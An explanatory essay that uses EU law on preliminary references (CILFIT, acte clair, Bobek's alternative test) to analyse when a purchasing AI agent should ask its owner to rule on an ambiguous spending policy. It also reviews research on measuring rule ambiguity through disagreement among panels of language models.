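The unruly passenger case also involved more than new facts. In the question as Bobek quotes it, the passenger's behaviour would count as extraordinary "unless" the airline contributed to it or failed to act on warning signs. That condition concerns what it means in general for an event to be beyond an airline's control. By Bobek's own criterion, asking a court to qualify a definition is asking it for interpretation.

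So at least two of the four incidents, the bird and the passenger, seem to have raised real questions of meaning, but each was tied to a particular event. If an answer covered only birds, the next court would have to ask about debris. Bobek proposed that courts put the question at a suitable level of abstraction and explain why they want more than another confirmation of the definition.

An agent can test whether to ask by drafting the general sentence it would like the head of procurement to add to the ruling. For the phone contract, it could at best write "phone contracts count as subscriptions", which adds nothing to a ruling about committed payments. For cloud storage, it could write "if the price depends on use, count the expected spending for the year". The agent should ask about cloud storage because that sentence would settle every such contract and the head of procurement might reject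 it. If the agent cannot write the sentence without naming a vendor or an invoice, its question is probably about facts.

This line allows some inconsistency. Bobek wanted uniform rules but accepted that different courts may reach different outcomes when applying them. A company can accept that too for an occasional odd contract. But if copies of an agent keep treating the same standard contract differently, the ruling is probably less clear than it looked, and the head of procurement should hear about it.

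### What the Court's short orders measure

Under Article 99 of its rules of procedure, the Court of Justice may answer a question by reasoned order, a short decision with reasons that is quicker than a full judgment, in three situations: the question is identical to one it has already answered, the reply follows clearly from its case-law, or the answer admits no reasonable doubt. The first two largely match the exception for points already decided. Article 53 allows an order when the Court clearly has no jurisdiction or a request is manifestly inadmissible. *That's an Order!* (Brekke, Naurin and colleagues, 2023) describes Article 99 as a partial solution to paralysing delays, because it lets the Court decide repetitive and legally undemanding cases without a judgment.

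Orders under Articles 53 and 99 closed 12% of the 561 preliminary ruling cases that the Court completed in 2025, or about 67, according to Gaudissart's *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the Court of Justice*. This figure is a poor measure of the share of references that courts need not have made.

Some of the 67 or so questions may have been worth asking. A request can be inadmissible because the national court left out the facts or did not explain why it needed an answer, even though the question itself may be important. A lower court may also refer a point that a last-instance court would have no duty to refer. And a question can be new when a court refers it but already answered by the time the Court of Justice reaches it, as in *Da Costa*.

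The figure also undercounts needless questions. Under Article 99, the Court "may" answer a repetitive question by order, so it can still give a full judgment instead. A national court can also withdraw its request, which is then removed from the register without an order under either article. References that concern only air passengers' compensation now go to the General Court, so the Court of Justice's figure will increasingly leave out the kind of case Bobek had in mind. The General Court received 65 requests across its six fields in 2025.

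Another of Gaudissart's figures may be a sign of more repetition. The share of all closed cases in which an Advocate General gave an opinion fell from 39% in 2024 to 31% in 2025, which he attributes mainly to a lack of new points of law. But that share includes appeals and direct actions, and a case without a new point of law can still need a decision.

A company could measure its agent better by recording why each unnecessary question wasn't needed. If the head of procurement often replies with a link to an earlier ruling, the agent is failing to find rulings or to apply them. If the answers often leave its action unchanged, it is misjudging whether the possible readings of the policy call for different actions. Questions returned for missing facts belong in a separate count, because the agent may have been right to ask them.

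## Judging whether the answer is beyond reasonable doubt: the acte clair test

Suppose the purchasing agent has one quote for the $5,400 subscription, the two readings of the rule lead to different actions, and the head of procurement has never said what "purchase" means. The agent can avoid asking only if one reading is so clearly right that nobody could reasonably doubt it. This is CILFIT's third exception, acte clair, and it is the hardest to apply because whoever would have to ask also judges whether there is any doubt.

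### The test in the wool case

The textile firms had lost twice by the time CILFIT reached Italy's Court of Cassation. They sued in 1974, arguing that the Italian statute, correctly read, set the levy at 70 lire per quintal of wool instead of 700. They added an argument based on the European regulation only on appeal. The ministry called the answer obvious because wool did not appear on the treaty's list of agricultural products.

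The firms, two governments and the European Commission gave the Court of Justice their views on how much doubt should trigger the duty to refer. The firms wanted a reference whenever a court had to interpret a European provision, even one that looked clear. Denmark thought the doubt had to be genuine, not just theoretical. The Commission had earlier said that courts need not refer when the answer is "obvious to any lawyer with a modicum of experience". It also urged great caution and expected that courts could properly refuse to refer in very few cases.

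The Court of Justice accepted the exception, but set a stricter standard than the Commission's moderately experienced lawyer. The correct application of EU law must be so obvious that it leaves no scope for reasonable doubt about how to resolve the question. Before reaching that conclusion, national judges have to be convinced that the answer would be "equally obvious" to the Court of Justice and to courts in every other member state. An Italian judge therefore has to consider how judges in Copenhagen or Paris would read the provision. The Court added three cautions:

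- EU legislation exists in several languages, all equally authentic, so interpreting a provision involves comparing the versions.
- EU law has its own terminology, and a legal concept may mean one thing in EU law and another in national law.
- A court must read each provision in its context and in the light of EU law as a whole, including its objectives and its state of development at the time.

A company policy raises similar difficulties on a smaller scale. The German version of the two-quote rule may use a word closer to "order" than to "purchase". The finance department may call every card payment a purchase, while the procurement office uses the word for a whole contract. A neighbouring rule that requires a director's signature for large annual commitments may show how the company usually counts recurring costs.

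The name "acte clair" comes from France, where only the executive could interpret treaties. *How to Make a Unicorn* (Petrić, 2021) explains that French courts avoided this restriction by declaring a treaty's meaning so clear that they had only to apply it. According to Bobek, France's highest administrative court began in 1964 to use the same approach to limit its duty to refer questions to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. A court that would rather not ask has a motive to find the text clear. An agent under pressure to finish an order quickly may also be biased towards finding its policy clear.

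Francesco Capotorti, the Advocate General in CILFIT, had rejected the French theory, arguing that a court can't know whether a provision is clear until it has interpreted it. Petrić thinks the Court of Justice agreed with Capotorti in substance, and that "acte clair" is a misleading label for what it decided. On this view, a judge who finds a provision clear must support that conclusion with arguments. An agent that followed this approach could not call the two-quote rule clear just because one meaning came to mind first. It would have to test the other meaning against the rule's wording and purpose and against related rules.

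### Whose doubt counts

A judge can feel certain about a provision on which other courts disagree. CILFIT does not settle whether there is reasonable doubt in that situation, because the test combines the judge's own conviction with the views of other courts. Bobek reviewed the later judgments and found that the Court of Justice sometimes treated doubt as the judge's state of mind and sometimes as a fact the judge should have noticed.

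In *Intermodal Transports* (2005), a court had to classify a product for customs duty. One party relied on a decision that a customs authority in another member state had issued to a different company for a similar product. The court thought that decision was wrong. The Court of Justice held that the judges had to "take particular care" because of the foreign decision, but could still rely on their own reading if they were convinced it was beyond reasonable doubt.

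*X and van Dijk* (2015) went further. A lower Dutch court had already sent the Court of Justice a question on the point that the Dutch Supreme Court had to decide, so at least one Dutch court was unsure of the answer. The Court of Justice held that the Supreme Court had to bear this in mind but could still treat the point as clear, without waiting for the answer to the lower court's question.

On the same day, in *Ferreira da Silva e Brito*, the Court of Justice found that a supreme court should have referred. Portugal's Supreme Court had interpreted the term "transfer of a business" in an EU directive without making a reference, and the claimants sued the Portuguese state. The Court of Justice repeated that contradictory decisions by other courts do not in themselves create a duty to refer. But Portuguese case-law on the term conflicted, and courts in many member states had found it difficult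 enough to refer questions to the Court of Justice. The Court treated these facts as establishing doubt, so the Supreme Court had to refer however sure it was of its own reading.

*Association France Nature Environnement* (2016) concerned an exceptional power to keep some effects of an unlawful national measure in force temporarily. A last-instance court that wants to use this power must refer if it has "the slightest doubt", and must show in detail that it has none. Bobek counts this judgment on the external side, which is debatable because a slight doubt is still a state of mind. The Court of Justice mainly raised the standard of proof, so that a judge could no longer simply assert certainty. It did so because misuse of the power could undermine the primacy of EU law over national law. This suggests that the required certainty depends partly on what the court is about to do.

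In *Commission v France* (2018), the case about the French court that departed from a judgment on British legislation, the Court of Justice did not defer to the French judges' own certainty. It found that reasonable doubt had existed, for two reasons. The judges could not have been certain that their reasoning would be equally obvious to the Court of Justice, and their reading differed from the one it later adopted. The first reason is CILFIT's own test. The second relies on hindsight, because a later disagreement shows that the French judges were wrong but not what they could have noticed at the time.

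The two judgments of 2015 are the hardest to reconcile. The difficulty in the Dutch case seemed confined to one country, while courts across the EU had struggled with "transfer of a business". Bobek rejected this as a way to distinguish the cases. CILFIT speaks of the courts of "other Member States", which might suggest that a disagreement within one country does not count, but the duty to refer exists to prevent wrong case-law from taking hold in any member state. It may matter more that a court asking a question shows only that it is unsure, while courts that give contradictory judgments have committed themselves to incompatible readings. People in the same position will then get different results until someone corrects one of the readings.

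This difference is useful for an agent. If a colleague has already asked the head of procurement what "purchase" means, then under *X and van Dijk* the agent could still decide for itself that the rule is clear, but it has little reason to when the answer may come the next day without extra work for the head of procurement. If two departments are already buying software under opposite readings, waiting won't help unless someone asks the head of procurement.

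### What national courts do

The Court of Justice's *Application of the Cilfit case-law by national courts or tribunals* (2019), a survey by its research department, examined how last-instance courts in the then 28 EU member states used the exception. No country's courts systematically went through all, or even some, of the CILFIT conditions before finding no reasonable doubt. Courts often examined only the conditions that supported the conclusion they intended to reach. Most had no definition of reasonable doubt, and many simply stated that the provision was clear.

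Some courts changed the standard. French supreme courts often asked whether a provision raised a "serious difficulty", which can allow more doubt than CILFIT does. A few courts, including Poland's Supreme Administrative Court, sometimes left out the word "reasonable", so that any doubt would require a reference. Courts also disagreed about complexity. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, thought a provision could not be clear if interpreting it took extensive reasoning, while Austria's Administrative Court held that a complex point does not in itself require a reference.

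Courts rarely did more than repeat the condition that the matter be equally obvious to other courts, but in one case the UK Supreme Court examined every argument against its intended reading and asked whether courts elsewhere could accept any of them "on any conventional basis of reasoning". An agent could use this method more easily than it could guess other people's opinions. It would write down the best argument for counting each monthly payment separately and consider whether a competent buyer could accept it.

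The survey found that courts in eleven countries had compared language versions, but usually only a few of them, most often English, French and German. Lithuania's Supreme Court once compared all the versions except Hungarian and Irish, because the Lithuanian text said "and" where the others said "or". No decision in the survey dealt directly with the special terminology of EU law.

Courts also relied on signs of doubt that CILFIT does not mention. Greek and British courts usually treated disagreement among their own judges as a reason to refer, but more courts elsewhere declined to refer despite such a split. Some Portuguese decisions considered how short a rule was, apparently assuming that short rules are easier to interpret. The two-quote rule is short but hard to interpret, because it uses only one word, "purchase", for several ways of paying. Some courts cited the delay a reference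 would cause. The UK Supreme Court once decided a point itself because the dispute was urgent, although it acknowledged that the answer was not acte clair.

The researchers concluded that many last-instance courts make "generous use" of their discretion. They warned that a court may apply the conditions without mentioning them, so the survey is a better record of what courts write than of how they think. The survey also examined how courts justified their decisions, not whether they read EU law correctly. It is therefore good evidence that courts do not follow CILFIT as written, but weak evidence that they make many mistakes as a result.

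### Bobek's objection and his alternative

Bobek thought the fault lay in the CILFIT test itself, which he said fails whether courts treat its conditions as a checklist or as a set of tools. No national judge can complete the checklist, because that would mean comparing every language version and knowing the state of EU law as a whole. If the conditions are only tools, each judge chooses which ones to use, and nobody can enforce the duty to refer without being arbitrary. Earlier Advocates General had made similar complaints. Nils Wahl compared finding a true acte clair to meeting a unicorn, and Christine Stix-Hackl said that checking every language version would place a "practically intolerable burden" on national courts.

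He also noted that the bodies responsible for enforcing the test did not apply it. The Court of Justice cited CILFIT in the later cases but never worked through its conditions. Constitutional courts that review refusals to refer mostly ask whether the refusal was arbitrary or lacked proper reasons. That fits his warning that the Court of Justice would be overwhelmed if national courts followed CILFIT strictly.

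The feasibility objection applies less to an agent, because a company policy may exist in two languages instead of 24, and an agent can read both versions and every related rule in seconds. The workload objection still applies, because the head of procurement's time is limited however fast the agent reads.

Bobek's deeper criticism was that the exception does not match the duty. The duty exists to keep the interpretation of EU law uniform, but the acte clair exception depends largely on whether one judge has doubts about one case. A judge who is certain and wrong need not refer, even if this adds to a conflict between courts, while a judge who is unsure about an oddity that will never recur must refer. He proposed that a last-instance court should have to refer when three conditions are met:

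1. The case raises a general question about what EU law means, as opposed to how it applies to particular facts.
2. There is objectively more than one reasonable interpretation.
3. The existing case-law of the Court of Justice does not supply the answer, or the national court wants to depart from it.

The first condition draws on the distinction between interpretation and application, and the third largely preserves the exception for points already decided. The second replaces acte clair and changes the judge's reason for referring from "I do not know" to "these are the alternatives I have to choose from". A judge must refer when facing two reasonable interpretations, even if one seems better, but has no duty to refer merely because they feel unsure.

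Bobek counted conflicting final decisions by national courts on the same rule as evidence of a second interpretation. He thought the next last-instance court that becomes aware of such a conflict must refer, whether the conflict is within one country or between several. Disagreement between a trial court and an appeal court in the same case is weaker evidence, because one of them may have made a mistake. The parties' arguments can also reveal a reasonable alternative. He did not expect judges to search foreign case-law for conflicts, but he thought they could not ignore one that a party had shown them.

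Like Bobek, the French government wanted to limit the duty to important questions and those likely to produce conflicting interpretations, but the German government and the Commission saw no reason to change CILFIT. Bobek anticipated the complaint that he was neglecting individual litigants in favour of the system, and replied that external signs of doubt would give litigants more to argue from than a judge's private uncertainty. This seems right where courts already disagree. It helps much less in an unusual case that is very important to the people involved, because the first condition may remove the duty to refer.

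### What the Court changed in 2021

In October 2021, in *Consorzio Italian Management*, the Court of Justice kept the three CILFIT exceptions. In *Cilfit Still Fits* (2022), Millet, who had worked on the draft of Bobek's Opinion, identifies several small changes to the third, acte clair. Two make the test easier to carry out. A national court need not examine every language version, but it must take account of differences it knows about, especially those a party has pointed out. It now has to consider whether the answer would be equally obvious to other courts of last instance, rather than to all courts in the other member states.

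The most important change is that another possible reading of a provision does not create reasonable doubt if no alternative seems "sufficiently plausible" to the national court, particularly in view of the provision's context and purpose. This matters for agents built on language models, which can produce a second reading of almost any sentence and would ask for rulings constantly if they referred each one. For example, someone could argue that "purchases" covers only physical goods, so software never needs a second quote. That reading is possible, but nothing in the rule supports it, and it would exempt much of what a modern company buys.

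The Court of Justice also said that a last-instance court must be "particularly vigilant" if it learns that courts have interpreted the provision differently, within one country or between countries. This partly answers the question that the two judgments of 2015 left open, because conflicts within a single country now plainly count. The court must examine the disagreement, but it need not refer the question if it still concludes that its own reading is beyond reasonable doubt.

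Another change Millet lists is that the interpretation of EU law, rather than its application, must now leave no room for doubt. But the Court's formal ruling at the end of the judgment, reproduced in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-561/19 / Judgment* (2021), still refers to the "correct application of EU law", so it would be unwise to rely much on the difference.

The Court of Justice kept the test even though its own researchers had found that national courts did not follow it. Millet attributes this partly to timing and circumstances. Judges consider whether a case is suitable for overturning settled law, and the Court evidently thought this one was not. The Italian judges mainly wanted to know whether they had to refer a second time, and the Court could answer them by restating what it had already decided. Bobic (2025) offers a reason that does not depend on the particular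 case. The Court relies on national supreme courts to enforce EU law and has an interest in giving them room to decide, but too much discretion may tempt them to shirk their obligations. On this account, CILFIT gave them some discretion, and in 2021 the Court added a duty to explain how they used it. The Court confirmed that duty in its *Remling* judgment of March 2026.

Commentators differ on whether the Court relaxed the test. Claassen, in *In the Courts the CJEU does not Trust?*, wrote a week after the judgment that the Court had "largely maintained its strict approach". Millet calls the changes to acte clair slight. Petrić thinks the judgment mostly clarified that CILFIT had always required national judges to interpret EU law by the Court of Justice's methods instead of their own country's. On that reading, CILFIT never required them to compare every language version, and the Court and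 Bobek differ little, since both require a national court to justify its interpretation.

Petrić is persuasive about the languages but seems to understate the difference over conflicting decisions. In *Ferreira da Silva e Brito*, conflicting national decisions, together with widespread difficulty elsewhere, were enough to require a reference. Under Bobek's proposal, a conflict between final decisions would be enough on its own. After 2021, a court that knows of such a conflict has to be vigilant. The Court relaxed its position on this point, at least in wording, and Petrić himself says it "readjusted" the earlier judgment.

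### The two tests applied to the subscription

For an agent, the views that matter are those of the head of procurement and others who apply the rule, such as buyers in other departments. Copies of the agent's model are poor substitutes for these people. The table shows what each test requires in four situations, assuming the readings lead to different actions and no ruling exists.

| Situation | CILFIT as restated in 2021 | Bobek's test |
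|---|---|---|
| No earlier readings on record | Ask, unless the rival reading is implausible | Ask, if both readings are reasonable |
| Two departments follow opposite readings | Examine the conflict closely, and ask if any reasonable doubt remains | Ask |
| An employee and a manager disagree about the current order | Weigh both arguments, and ask if reasonable doubt remains | Ask only if both readings are reasonable |
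| An unclear clause that will probably never recur | Ask | No duty to ask |

#### No earlier readings

The agent would start with the arguments for each reading. The rule's purpose favours counting the full year, since companies usually require quotes to avoid overpaying. If each payment were a separate purchase, a vendor could sell a $58,800 contract on one quote by billing $4,900 a month. Ordinary speech also favours this reading, since people talk of buying a subscription, not of buying it again every month.

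The monthly reading is also defensible. The rule does not mention contracts or commitments. If finance records each card charge as a purchase, staff may reasonably compare that charge with the limit. The head of procurement may also have chosen $5,000 partly to spare people paperwork on modest bills like this one for $450.

Under the CILFIT test, the agent has to consider whether the annual reading would be equally obvious to the head of procurement and to an experienced buyer elsewhere in the company. It probably would not be, so the agent should ask for a ruling. But under the 2021 judgment, an agent impressed by the $58,800 example might decide that the monthly reading is not sufficiently plausible, treat the annual reading as clear and collect a second quote. Another agent with the same documents might find the monthly reading plausible and ask. The result depends on how easily the agent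 is convinced, and its confidence may be a poor guide to whether it is right.

Bobek's test is firmer here. The agent must ask, even if it strongly prefers the annual reading, because what "purchase" means for subscriptions is a general question that will come up again, there is no ruling on it, and a sensible buyer could accept the argument for either reading. His proposal gives an agent more room to decide alone on rare or factual questions, which fits its reputation as a loosening, but less room on a common question with two respectable answers.

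The test still requires judgment, since someone has to decide which readings are reasonable. But the agent has to put the alternative into words, and a person can check a statement like "Some buyers may compare each card charge with the limit, because finance records it as a purchase" in a way they can't check "90% sure".

#### Two departments with different readings

Now suppose the marketing department tells its staff, in a buying guide, to compare each monthly charge with the $5,000 limit, while the engineering department tells its staff, in another guide, to compare the total for the whole contract. Each department has placed orders following its own guide. Neither guide is a ruling, because neither department owns the policy.

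Under the restated CILFIT test, the agent has to find out why the guides differ before deciding whether to ask. If marketing wrote its guide when it bought only services that it could cancel after any month, the guide does not address a twelve-month commitment, and the conflict is only apparent. If marketing uses the guide for annual contracts too, the agent can hardly be convinced that its own reading is equally obvious to everyone else, because a whole department disagrees. It should then ask, although the 2021 judgment would still let it conclude that marketing was plainly wrong.

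Bobek's test would require the agent to ask once it had confirmed that both guides cover the same kind of contract. The agent would not have to work out which department was right. This is the better rule for a company, because only the head of procurement can end the conflict. Even if the agent reads the policy correctly, marketing will carry on as before.

The agent needs evidence that the departments interpret the rule differently, and past orders alone may mislead it. If marketing bought a subscription on one quote, the buyer may have overlooked the rule, or the vendor may have been the only supplier. Bobek asked for a difference that courts had stated in final decisions. The nearest equivalent in a company is a written guide or a recorded reason for a completed order. An argument between an employee and a manager about the current order is more like a disagreement within a single court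 case. One of them may be mistaken, so the agent should consider whether both positions are reasonable before it treats them as a conflict.

An agent can also be expected to search more than a court can. Bobek would not require national judges to look for conflicts, because few could survey the case-law of every member state. An agent with access to the company's buying guides and order notes can search them in minutes, so it would be odd to excuse it for missing a conflict that nobody mentioned. A reasonable rule would require the agent to search once for each recurring question, within the records it may see, and save what it finds.

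#### A clause that will not recur

The two tests give opposite results when a doubt is real but unlikely to come up again. Suppose a consultant offers a non-refundable contract that costs $4,000 if a planned merger fails and $40,000 if it goes through. The agent has one quote and can't tell whether the purchase is above $5,000. CILFIT requires it to ask, because the answer is far from obvious. Bobek's test doesn't, since a question tied to one merger is not general, though the agent may still choose to ask.

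That result makes more sense for the EU than for a company. The Court of Justice has to keep the law uniform across 27 countries, and it can leave an unusual case to a competent national court. The head of procurement also wants consistent rules, but doesn't want to spend $40,000 without comparing prices. A company that adopted Bobek's test would need an exception for serious, irreversible steps, so that the agent would still ask about the consultant's contract even though no other order will depend on the answer.

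## Estimating how doubtful a rule is to an AI agent

Under the acte clair test, an agent must judge whether other competent readers would find its answer equally obvious. It can try to imagine their views, as national judges do, or it can give several readers the rule and the case and count their answers. Researchers have started to measure how ambiguous rules are by counting answers, mostly with language models as the readers.

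### Counting verdicts

Suppose ten readers receive the two-quote rule and the facts of the $450-a-month subscription, and each decides separately whether the order needs a second quote. A standard measure of their disagreement is Shannon entropy. If p is the share who answer yes, the entropy is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

It is 0 when all ten agree and 1 when they split evenly. A nine-to-one split gives 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or 0.47, so a single dissenter produces almost half of the maximum. A six-to-four split gives 0.97, nearly the same as an even split.

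Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, use a similar score, four times the product of the two shares, which gives 0.36 and 0.96 for the same splits. They ask each reader two questions, whether the policy permits something and whether it prohibits it. A reader who answers no to both questions counts as undecided, and ten undecided readers produce the maximum score even though none of them contradicts another. That suits the subscription, since an honest buyer might say the wording doesn't settle it. A model that may only answer yes or no has to choose one interpretation, as *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out, and the doubt disappears from the record.

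These scores describe one case, so the agent should vary the facts. All ten readers may agree that a $20,000 server needs a second quote and still disagree about subscriptions. They may also agree about this subscription for different reasons. Some might count the year's total, while others assume the vendor will bill the whole year at once. Changing the billing terms would reveal this difference. Dong and colleagues average their score over many cases for this reason.

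A small panel can also miss a minority view. If one in ten competent readers would reject the annual reading, ten independent readers would all accept it about 35% of the time.

### Disagreement over a model's constitution

He and colleagues measured entropy for 56 rules they adapted from the principles Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023. They used five open-weight models as readers: two versions of Qwen, two of Gemma and one of Llama. Each model saw a real exchange from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and judged whether the chatbot's response complied with one rule.

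In a sample of 1,000 exchanges, 20 of the 56 rules divided the panel more than half the time. The most divisive rule required a response to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", among other things. It split the panel in 94% of exchanges, with an average entropy of 0.81. On a panel of five, a four-to-one split has an entropy of 0.72 and a three-to-two split has 0.97, so the panel must have split three to two in roughly half of the exchanges. The panel probably disagreed so often because most conversations have nothing to do with equality. One model can pass a response about cooking because it denies nobody's rights, while another fails it because it never mentions them.

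He and colleagues then tested two remedies on 5,000 exchanges. One gave all five models the same instruction on how to read the rule. They adapted twelve such instructions from legal canons, such as following the words' ordinary meaning or the rule's purpose, or treating anything the rule does not mention as outside it. The table shows the average entropy for the five most disputed rules, with no instruction and with whichever instruction worked best.

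| What the rule asks of a response | No instruction | Best instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Recognize universal equality | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Show a desire solely for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Show flexibility and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Minimize assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Show caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.42 |

The best instruction lowered entropy by a quarter to a third, but this somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the best of the twelve instructions was chosen after the results were known. No instruction was best for every rule. The instruction to read for purpose cut disagreement about the assumptions rule from 0.59 to 0.40 but raised it for the human control rule from 0.64 to 0.66.

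The other remedy was to rewrite the rule. A single Qwen model judged each response under all twelve instructions, standing in for twelve readers, and a smaller model rewrote the five rules these readers disagreed on most. Entropy for the original rules ranged from 0.27 to 0.41. Among the rewrites that most of the seven human annotators thought had kept the meaning, the best had entropies of 0.02 to 0.10. This effect is much larger than that of the first remedy, but the two are not directly comparable because the first was measured with five models and the second with one model under different instructions.

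Some of the agreement also came from changing what the rule demands. The original rule on torture required responses to "discourage and oppose" it, whereas the rewrite only forbids promoting or condoning it. A response about cooking clearly satisfies the rewrite but arguably not the original. One prompting-only method turned a rule about long-term risks to humanity into a demand for a "safety-promoting song or rhyme". An agent could suggest clearer wording for the two-quote rule, but the head of procurement would have to approve it.

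### Finding the unclear clause

A policy's owner can also use disagreement to find where the text needs work. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, wrote more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, and compared the responses of twelve models. Five were from OpenAI, which trains its models to follow its Model Spec. Three of the twelve models, including OpenAI's o3, judged by majority vote whether these five models' responses complied with that document. All five OpenAI models failed the check on 9.7% of the requests where their responses differed most, against 0.7% where they differed least. When the researchers read such requests, they found principles that contradict each other or allow several interpretations.

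The judges were not a fully consistent standard, since any two of them agreed on only 68% to 77% of responses. If a single judge's objection counts as a failure, the 9.7% becomes 49.4%. Their disagreements were still informative. In one case, a user asked for a bank's method of assessing loans, and the response gave a simplified teaching example. Claude 4 Sonnet passed it as educational, while OpenAI's o3 failed it for not warning that it wasn't professional financial advice. The Model Spec's owners could settle many such cases by saying whether a teaching example counts as advice.

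It helps to record each reader's reasons along with the verdict. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two models applied the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky. When they disagreed about whether a post was rude, one mostly cited the definition of rudeness and the other the exceptions to it. If readers who want a second quote cite the rule on large annual commitments, and the others cite the way finance records card payments, the agent knows what to ask about.

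Asking a model directly how ambiguous a policy is works less well than simulating readers who apply it. Dong and colleagues wrote 20 university policies on free speech and had people apply them to 20 real campus controversies, with 30 people for each policy. When simulated readers did the same exercise, their ranking of the policies by ambiguity had a correlation of 0.48 with the human ranking. A model's direct ratings matched the human ranking much less closely. The researchers also wrote policies to sound clearer or vaguer than they were in use, and direct ratings ranked these in nearly the reverse of the intended order.

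A correlation of 0.48 in one field is only moderate support for simulated readers. Evidence from real disputes is even rarer. Dong and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Hall and Paschal, in which a model scored the clarity of prediction-market contracts. When a contract that later ended in dispute was paired with one that did not, the scores could be used to identify the disputed one about 75% of the time.

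### Rewording the question

A model's reading may depend on the question's wording. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 138 insurance claims and asked in nine ways whether the policy covered each one. The wordings reversed "yes or no", added a "not", or asked whether the model disagreed with a statement. In 2,061 of 2,070 combinations of model and claim, the model gave both answers at least once.

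This result is less bad than it sounds, because some of the wordings were double negatives that confuse people too, and many of the models were small. GPT-4, the strongest of them, gave the same answer to at least seven of the nine wordings for 125 of the 138 claims. But wording still sometimes affects stronger models. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) compared a rule engine with three frontier models on 949 legal test cases, and most of the differences between the engine and GPT-5.4 were due to the wording of the prompt.

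Rewording the policy can have the same effect. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes a DeepSeek model judging whether another agent had broken a policy by republishing copyrighted public-health material. The model answered "safe" all three times with the original wording, but "unsafe" when the researchers replaced some of the policy's words with synonyms or moved an exception to the front. Repeating the original question would not have revealed any doubt, so an agent that consults a single model should at least vary the wording of the rule and the question.

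It can also vary the form of the answer. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), a model wrote specifications of the same programming task in two languages. The versions in each language mostly agreed with one another, but the leading version in one language conflicted with the leading version in the other. The task was to check whether a word, or any rotation of its letters, appears inside another word, and the instructions did not cover the case where the second word is empty. A purchasing agent could write the two-quote rule both as a spreadsheet formula and as a checklist for new buyers. If the formula tests each invoice and the checklist mentions the contract total, the agent has found that the rule is ambiguous about which amount counts.

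### Why copies make a poor panel

The easiest panel to assemble is ten copies of the agent's own model, but a model's agreement with itself may prove little about whether a rule is clear. In experiments by He and colleagues, the equality rule produced the most disagreement among five models, but the least of all 56 rules when one Qwen model read it under the twelve instructions. Its entropy was 0.81 across the five models and at most 0.03 with Qwen alone, so an agent that consulted only Qwen would have concluded that the rule was clear.

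Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent information a panel contains. If k readers make errors with an average correlation of r, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent readers. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one everyday sentence follows from another, and counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent readers. However many similar models joined, the panel could not exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Ten copies of one model would do worse. If their errors had a correlation of 0.9, they would be worth 1.1 readers.

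This makes a panel's unanimity weaker evidence that a rule is clear. If one in ten competent readers rejects the annual reading, two independent readers will both accept it 81% of the time, while ten will all accept it only 35% of the time. Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and differed from the human majority on 9.1% of those. If the models had voted independently, the error rate would have been about 0.02%. The items were not company policies, though Dong and colleagues consider the task closely analogous to judging whether a policy permits something.

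Legal questions can produce shared errors as well. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) tested nine model configurations on cases governed by either the old or the new version of a statute. All nine scored above 70% under the new law and below 25% under the old one, so any two must have been wrong together on at least half of the old-law cases. The newer GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 models also did worse on the old law. A purchasing agent could face this problem with an order placed before a policy changed.

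### Other models, past decisions and staff

Models from other families are the easiest addition, and the equality rule shows that they can reveal a doubt that one model misses. The benefit shrinks quickly as more models are added. In Kohli's data, five models were equivalent to about two independent readers, and the next four added only 0.2 of a reader. Choosing the best model from each of the seven families gave the equivalent of 1.9 readers, slightly less than the full panel, because the best models tended to fail on the same items. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which covered 349 models in its largest comparison, also found that more accurate models agree more when they are wrong. Better models may therefore make each verdict more reliable without making the panel more independent.

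Past decisions provide information that no panel of models has. The buying guides in which marketing and engineering read "purchase" differently are evidence of doubt even if every model prefers the annual reading. Earlier rulings by the head of procurement are more valuable because they also show how that person tends to read rules. The agent can test the panel by giving it an old question without the answer and comparing its verdicts with the ruling. But a company may have only a handful of rulings, mostly on questions that somebody found hard enough to ask.

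Human readers seem to be more independent of one another than models are. Kohli estimated that ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent readers, roughly twice as many as the nine models. Buyers who learned the rules from the same manager may be less independent than the people Kohli studied, and their time costs money. The agent could ask three buyers from different departments about recurring doubts and rely on models for the rest. Kohli leaves open whether mixed panels of people and models would recover much independence.

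Staff will probably give more useful answers if they see concrete orders. *Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets online communities write instructions for a shared bot and generates situations that might divide the members. Participants found these better than ordinary test cases at revealing disagreement. Buyers who all accept "purchases above $5,000 need two quotes" may not discover that they disagree about it until they see an order for $450 a month, which comes to $5,400 a year.

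### Doubts that a model invents

A panel can also find doubt where competent people would see none. Language models argue fluently for either side of a question, so a good argument from one is weak evidence that a rule is doubtful. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), three models answered 500 legal questions, and sometimes a model favoured opposing parties in different answers to the same question. A legal expert reviewed pairs of these conflicting answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them.

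All three models were unstable on only 24 of the 500 questions, and most of the instability was specific to one model. Instability in a single model may well come from the model itself, so the rule is a more likely cause when several models are unstable on the same question.

The agent is less likely to invent doubt about a rule if it asks for verdicts instead of arguments. A model asked to defend the view that "purchases" covers only physical goods will do so, but if the agent asks ten readers whether a software order needs a second quote, probably few will say no for that reason. Instructions on how to read the rule can also invent doubt. A model told to ignore anything the rule does not mention might exempt all subscriptions, though no buyer at the company reads rules that way.

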